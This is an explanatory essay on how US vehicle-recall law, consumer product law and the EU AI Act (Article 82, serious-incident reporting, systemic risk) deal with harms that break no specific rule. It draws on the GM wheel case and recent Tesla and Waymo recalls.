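A British oil platform may not operate until a regulator accepts its safety case, but American carmakers certify their own vehicles and can sell them straight away. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) mostly acts later, through recalls. Under the recall statute, *49 USC 30118*, a vehicle can be recalled because it fails to meet a federal safety standard, such as the one for brakes, or because it has a defect "related to motor vehicle safety". The first ground is law-based, while the second is harm-based because it depends on whether the defect creates an unreasonable risk of crashes, injuries or deaths. A vehicle that meets every standard can still be recalled on the second ground.

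### What counts as a defect

The leading case concerned about 200,000 General Motors (GM) pickup trucks from the 1960 to 1965 model years. These trucks had an optional three-piece wheel, and some of the wheels broke. GM blamed owners for overloading the trucks, often with heavy campers. The government sued to make GM warn the owners, and produced 160 sworn statements reporting 436 broken wheels.

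In *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), the D.C. Circuit held that a vehicle has a defect if it suffers "a significant number of failures in normal operation", which includes any misuse the manufacturer could reasonably foresee. The court rejected both the trial judge's ruling that a large number of failures was a defect whatever the cause, and GM's argument that only failures within its specified weight limits should count. GM could hardly deny that it had foreseen overloading, since its lawyer had told the regulator that "everybody knows that trucks are overloaded on occasion". Failures from ordinary wear do not count, and neither would the collapse of a wheel under four times its specified load.

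A "significant" number of failures only has to be more than trivial. The government's statistician estimated that a fuller survey of owners would have found 1,503 failures. That is under 0.2% of the 810,000 wheels GM had fitted, but the court thought the evidence clearly showed a significant number. Courts also consider how often similar parts fail and how much the vehicle's safety depends on the part.

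If a part meant to last as long as the truck breaks, the government does not have to explain why. The manufacturer instead has to prove that the owner abused the truck in an unforeseeable way. GM won a trial on that question because some of the government's own witnesses had plainly overloaded their trucks. The overloading was partly excusable, because a plate on each truck gave a maximum weight of 7,500 pounds when the true limit was between 5,500 and 6,700.

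A defect leads to a recall only if it also creates an unreasonable risk, and nobody in the GM case disputed that it did. NHTSA (2016) explained in a bulletin on automated vehicles that this part of the test concerns future harm. In a 1977 case about carburettors that could cause engine fires, the same appeals court held that even an "exceedingly small" number of injuries would be too many. NHTSA considers software defective if engineers know why it is hazardous, even if it has never failed on the road. By contrast, most kinds of incident that developers must report under California's SB 53 count only if they have caused harm.

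### Automated driving

NHTSA usually writes standards only for proven technologies, so it has few for automated driving. In a 2016 bulletin, it told manufacturers that it would use its authority over defects in the meantime.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars with Autosteer, a feature that steers while the driver supervises. NHTSA had first investigated 11 incidents in which Teslas using Autosteer encountered parked emergency vehicles. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) describes the defect as controls that "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". The GM case supports treating this as a defect, because a carmaker can foresee that some drivers will stop paying attention, just as GM could foresee overloading. Tesla did not accept NHTSA's analysis, but agreed to add more prominent alerts and suspend Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to supervise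 it. NHTSA later opened an inquiry into whether those changes were adequate.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs robotaxis with no human driver to blame for a crash. Its reports to NHTSA on four recalls in 2025 and 2026 name no safety standard that the cars breached. The earliest, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), covers 1,212 vehicles and 16 injury-free collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers.

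A single event led to another recall. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and kept going. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company restricted where its cars could drive that day, and decided four days later to recall all 3,791 affected vehicles. The car may well have broken no traffic law. If recalls required a breach of an existing rule, Waymo might have had no duty to report the problem.

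Some of the other faults involved illegal driving. In autumn 2025 Waymo cars stopped for school buses and then drove off while the buses' stop arms were still out. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a feature meant to keep the cars from holding up buses. After an update, the software could classify a waiting car as being in the bus's way and move it. The federal accident investigator NTSB notes that failing to stay stopped for a school bus violates Texas law, and Waymo knew of 12 citations. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked about the system's ability to follow traffic laws on school buses. But the citations were only evidence of the danger. The first event Waymo identified counted towards the recall even though it had led to no citation.

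A recall repair may not work. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that NHTSA began examining Waymo's school bus fix on 6 November 2026 because most of the reported incidents happened after the company had finished installing it.

Waymo's cars had similar trouble with freeway construction zones. The company's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 cases from April and May in which cars entered them. Waymo changed its software and returned to freeways on 25 June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports 11 more incidents in closed lanes from 1 October to 9 November. None caused a collision or an injury, but California banned the cars from its freeways as "an imminent hazard to public safety".

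Waymo announced two more recalls on 20 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Each appears to cover Waymo's whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo is keeping its cars off freeways until it has a lasting fix. The other concerns cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand.

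Waymo also says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If a recall sends passengers back to ordinary taxis, it could cause more crashes than it prevents. The defect test mostly avoids this problem because it concerns a particular fault, which a company can often fix without withdrawing the whole fleet. But the test also allows comparisons with similar products, and it isn't clear whether a robotaxi should be compared with another robotaxi or with a human driver. Before deciding on the school bus recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses improperly.

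Safety standards may not suit new kinds of vehicle. In September 2026 Tesla began running a few Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel, pedals or ordinary mirrors, in Austin, Texas. It certified that they met all *applicable* standards. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026), partly to examine how far Tesla had relied on its own judgment that some standards did not apply. A standard for brake pedals may make little sense for a car without them, but passengers still need a way to stop the car in an emergency. If the lack of one made the Cybercab dangerous, NHTSA could treat the car as defective even if Tesla was right about the standards.

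### Consumer products

A similar duty covers most household goods in the United States. Under the Consumer Product Safety Act, companies that make, import or sell a product must report it to the Consumer Product Safety Commission if it breaks a safety rule. They must also report a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. They normally have 24 hours to report after getting information that reasonably supports one of these conclusions.

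Suppose a software update makes a smart oven switch itself on at night. The manufacturer must report the danger without waiting for a fire, even if no standard mentions software updates. This duty is much less useful for harms other than physical injury. If the oven's voice assistant gave its owner ruinous financial advice, the manufacturer would probably have nothing to report.

### Article 82 of the EU AI Act

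The European Union built its AI Act, adopted in 2024, on the same kind of law. EU product rules generally require a manufacturer to check that a product meets requirements before selling it, and national authorities can investigate afterwards. The AI Act applies this method to "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, lending, education and emergency services. It leaves cars largely to separate vehicle-approval rules.

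The EU AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, whether or not the harm is unlawful. Article 82 follows from that definition and lets authorities take action against a high-risk system that complies with the act but still presents a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or other public interests. EU legislators took this provision from a 2008 template for product laws.

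Suppose an AI system ranks emergency calls. The provider (the act's term for the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name) has met all the requirements on testing, documentation and human oversight. After several months, doctors notice that the system gives low priority to people who describe a heart attack calmly. The procedure would be roughly as follows:

1. The national authority evaluates the system and consults the relevant public body that protects fundamental rights.
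2. If it finds that the system complies but is still dangerous, it orders the company to remove the risk by a deadline.
3. The provider must correct every affected copy on the EU market, including those in other countries.
4. The national government informs the European Commission, the EU's executive body, which decides whether the order was justified.

Calm speakers are not a protected group, so discrimination law would do little to help them. Under Article 82, the authority needs to show only that the system endangers them. The provider's compliance still matters, because a company that has broken no rule should face an order to repair the system before any fine is considered. Article 82 is therefore less harsh than it may look to a company that complied in good faith.

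### Which incidents companies must report

The same act's reporting rule depends partly on whether a law was broken. Providers of high-risk systems must tell the authorities about any "serious incident" that their system directly or indirectly leads to. The definition covers three types of harm and one type of legal breach. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, published a similar but broader definition of an "AI incident" in 2024.

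| | EU serious incident | OECD AI incident |
|---|---|---|
| People | Death or serious harm to health | Any injury or harm to health |
| Infrastructure | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Any disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Rights | Breach of EU-law obligations meant to protect fundamental rights | Violation of human rights, or breach of legal obligations meant to protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights |
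| Property and surroundings | Serious harm to property or the environment | Harm to property, communities or the environment |

If one of the calm callers died because of the low ranking, the provider would have to report it, whether or not anyone had broken the law. Suppose instead that hiring software rejects 30,000 qualified applicants across Europe because they typed their names in lower case. Nobody has died or fallen seriously ill, and no critical infrastructure has been disrupted. Lost wages are not harm to property in the ordinary sense. The remaining ground for reporting concerns fundamental rights, but EU equality law does not protect people based on how they type.

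A lawyer for the applicants could invoke data protection law, which protects a fundamental right and requires companies to process personal data fairly. That argument might succeed, but the provider could reasonably conclude that it had nothing to report. An authority could try to use Article 82 against the software on the ground that it harms other public interests, but the authority would first have to learn about the problem, and the reporting rule might not ensure that it does.

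The part of the definition that covers rights is difficult to apply even where discrimination law clearly matters. If the software rejected people who had moved home often, the provider would have to predict whether a court would call this unlawful discrimination, as employers would have had to under Colorado's 2024 act. The provider would generally have 15 days to report a serious incident after becoming aware of it, compared with 90 days under the Colorado act.

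This limb is still there for a good reason. A wrongful refusal of asylum or a secret political profile may injure nobody physically. The drafters wanted to include such harms without making companies report every unfair decision, so they used existing rights law to set the boundary.

The OECD's definition of an AI incident would cover many smaller events, such as a robot breaking a worker's finger, which probably wouldn't be serious enough for the EU definition. The OECD also defines an "AI hazard" as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The empty Waymo car on the flooded road would fit that definition even if it had not been damaged. The OECD lists human rights violations separately from breaches of law, so a violation could count as an incident even in a country with weak laws. The lower-case typists might fall outside the OECD's incident definition too, unless someone could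 argue convincingly that they were a harmed "community".

The OECD's definition can be broad because it imposes no duty. Governments and researchers use it to collect comparable information, and including a doubtful case causes them few problems.

### Systemic risk and lawful manipulation

The act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Providers of the most capable models have duties concerning "systemic risk", meaning a risk that is specific to these models' most advanced capabilities, can spread widely and has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact may come from a model's reach, or from foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A risk can meet this definition even if no one breaks a law.

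A model is presumed to fall under these duties if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. The developer must then assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. In July 2025, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice, drafted by independent experts, that gives more detail. Companies that sign it must always consider four systemic risks: loss of control over a model, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

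The code describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, aimed at large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. Suppose a political group uses a model to hold long private conversations with five million voters, playing on each person's fears. Election law may not prohibit any of the model's statements. A developer that has signed the code would still have to consider, before releasing the model, whether the model made such a campaign possible and how much damage could result. SB 53 would not treat the campaign as a catastrophic risk, since it kills nobody and destroys no property.

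The code does not necessarily stop the developer from releasing the model. Each company sets out in its own safety framework how much risk it will accept, and the Commission's AI Office checks whether the company has met its duties. Developers therefore still make the first judgement, as they do in California, but about a wider range of harms.

### What is in force

EU legislators amended the act in 2026 through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which mainly delayed the rules for high-risk systems. Cooley reports that the regulation took effect on 27 July.

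| Part of the act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| The first eight banned practices | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties on general-purpose models, including systemic risk | 2 August 2025 |
| Duties to tell people about AI interactions and AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 |
| Two further banned practices | 2 December 2026 |
| Requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 |
| Requirements for high-risk systems in products | 2 August 2028 |

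The original EU AI Act would have covered high-risk systems from August 2026, or from August 2027 if they were inside products. Amendments have since changed both dates, and Leaseurope gives the new ones. The guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the amendments did not roll back any rules already in force. They also gave the AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

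Article 82 and the duty to report serious incidents concern high-risk systems, so they will have little effect before December 2027. Until then, the emergency-call system and the hiring software would mostly be regulated under other laws. Legislators have kept the definition of risk but postponed much of what was meant to follow from it.

### The complaint about vagueness

Businesses complain that they cannot tell in advance what such broad terms require. When Meta refused to sign the code of practice in July 2025, its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainties for developers. Others object to the act's overall burden. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) accuses the EU of overregulation and describes the 2026 changes as more cosmetic than real.

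The complaint about vagueness is strongest for manipulation. Advertisers, charities and politicians all try to change people's behaviour, and many adapt their message to the audience. The code gives no figure for how large a population must be, or how far a model must distort people's beliefs, before ordinary persuasion becomes harmful manipulation. The act's ban on manipulative AI systems has a similar problem. It covers "purposefully manipulative" techniques that have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting behaviour and are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. This leaves it unclear whether anyone has to intend the distortion, because the word "purposefully" suggests that someone might have to, even though the ban also refers to effects.

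Vague wording is most harmful in the ban, because a company that misreads the ban risks a large fine. Under the code, a developer that is unsure whether a model could manipulate voters can test the model and record the results. An order under Article 82 specifies the risk a company must remove, although the company may not have been able to predict it would receive one.

Courts can also clarify vague terms, but only when cases reach them, which takes time. Congress used the word "defect" in the vehicle safety act of 1966 without properly explaining it. No appeals court interpreted that part of the act until the GM case in 1975, a dispute over wheels that the company had stopped offering ten years earlier. European companies may have to wait years for rulings on what counts as a risk under Article 82, and delaying the high-risk rules has delayed the first cases.
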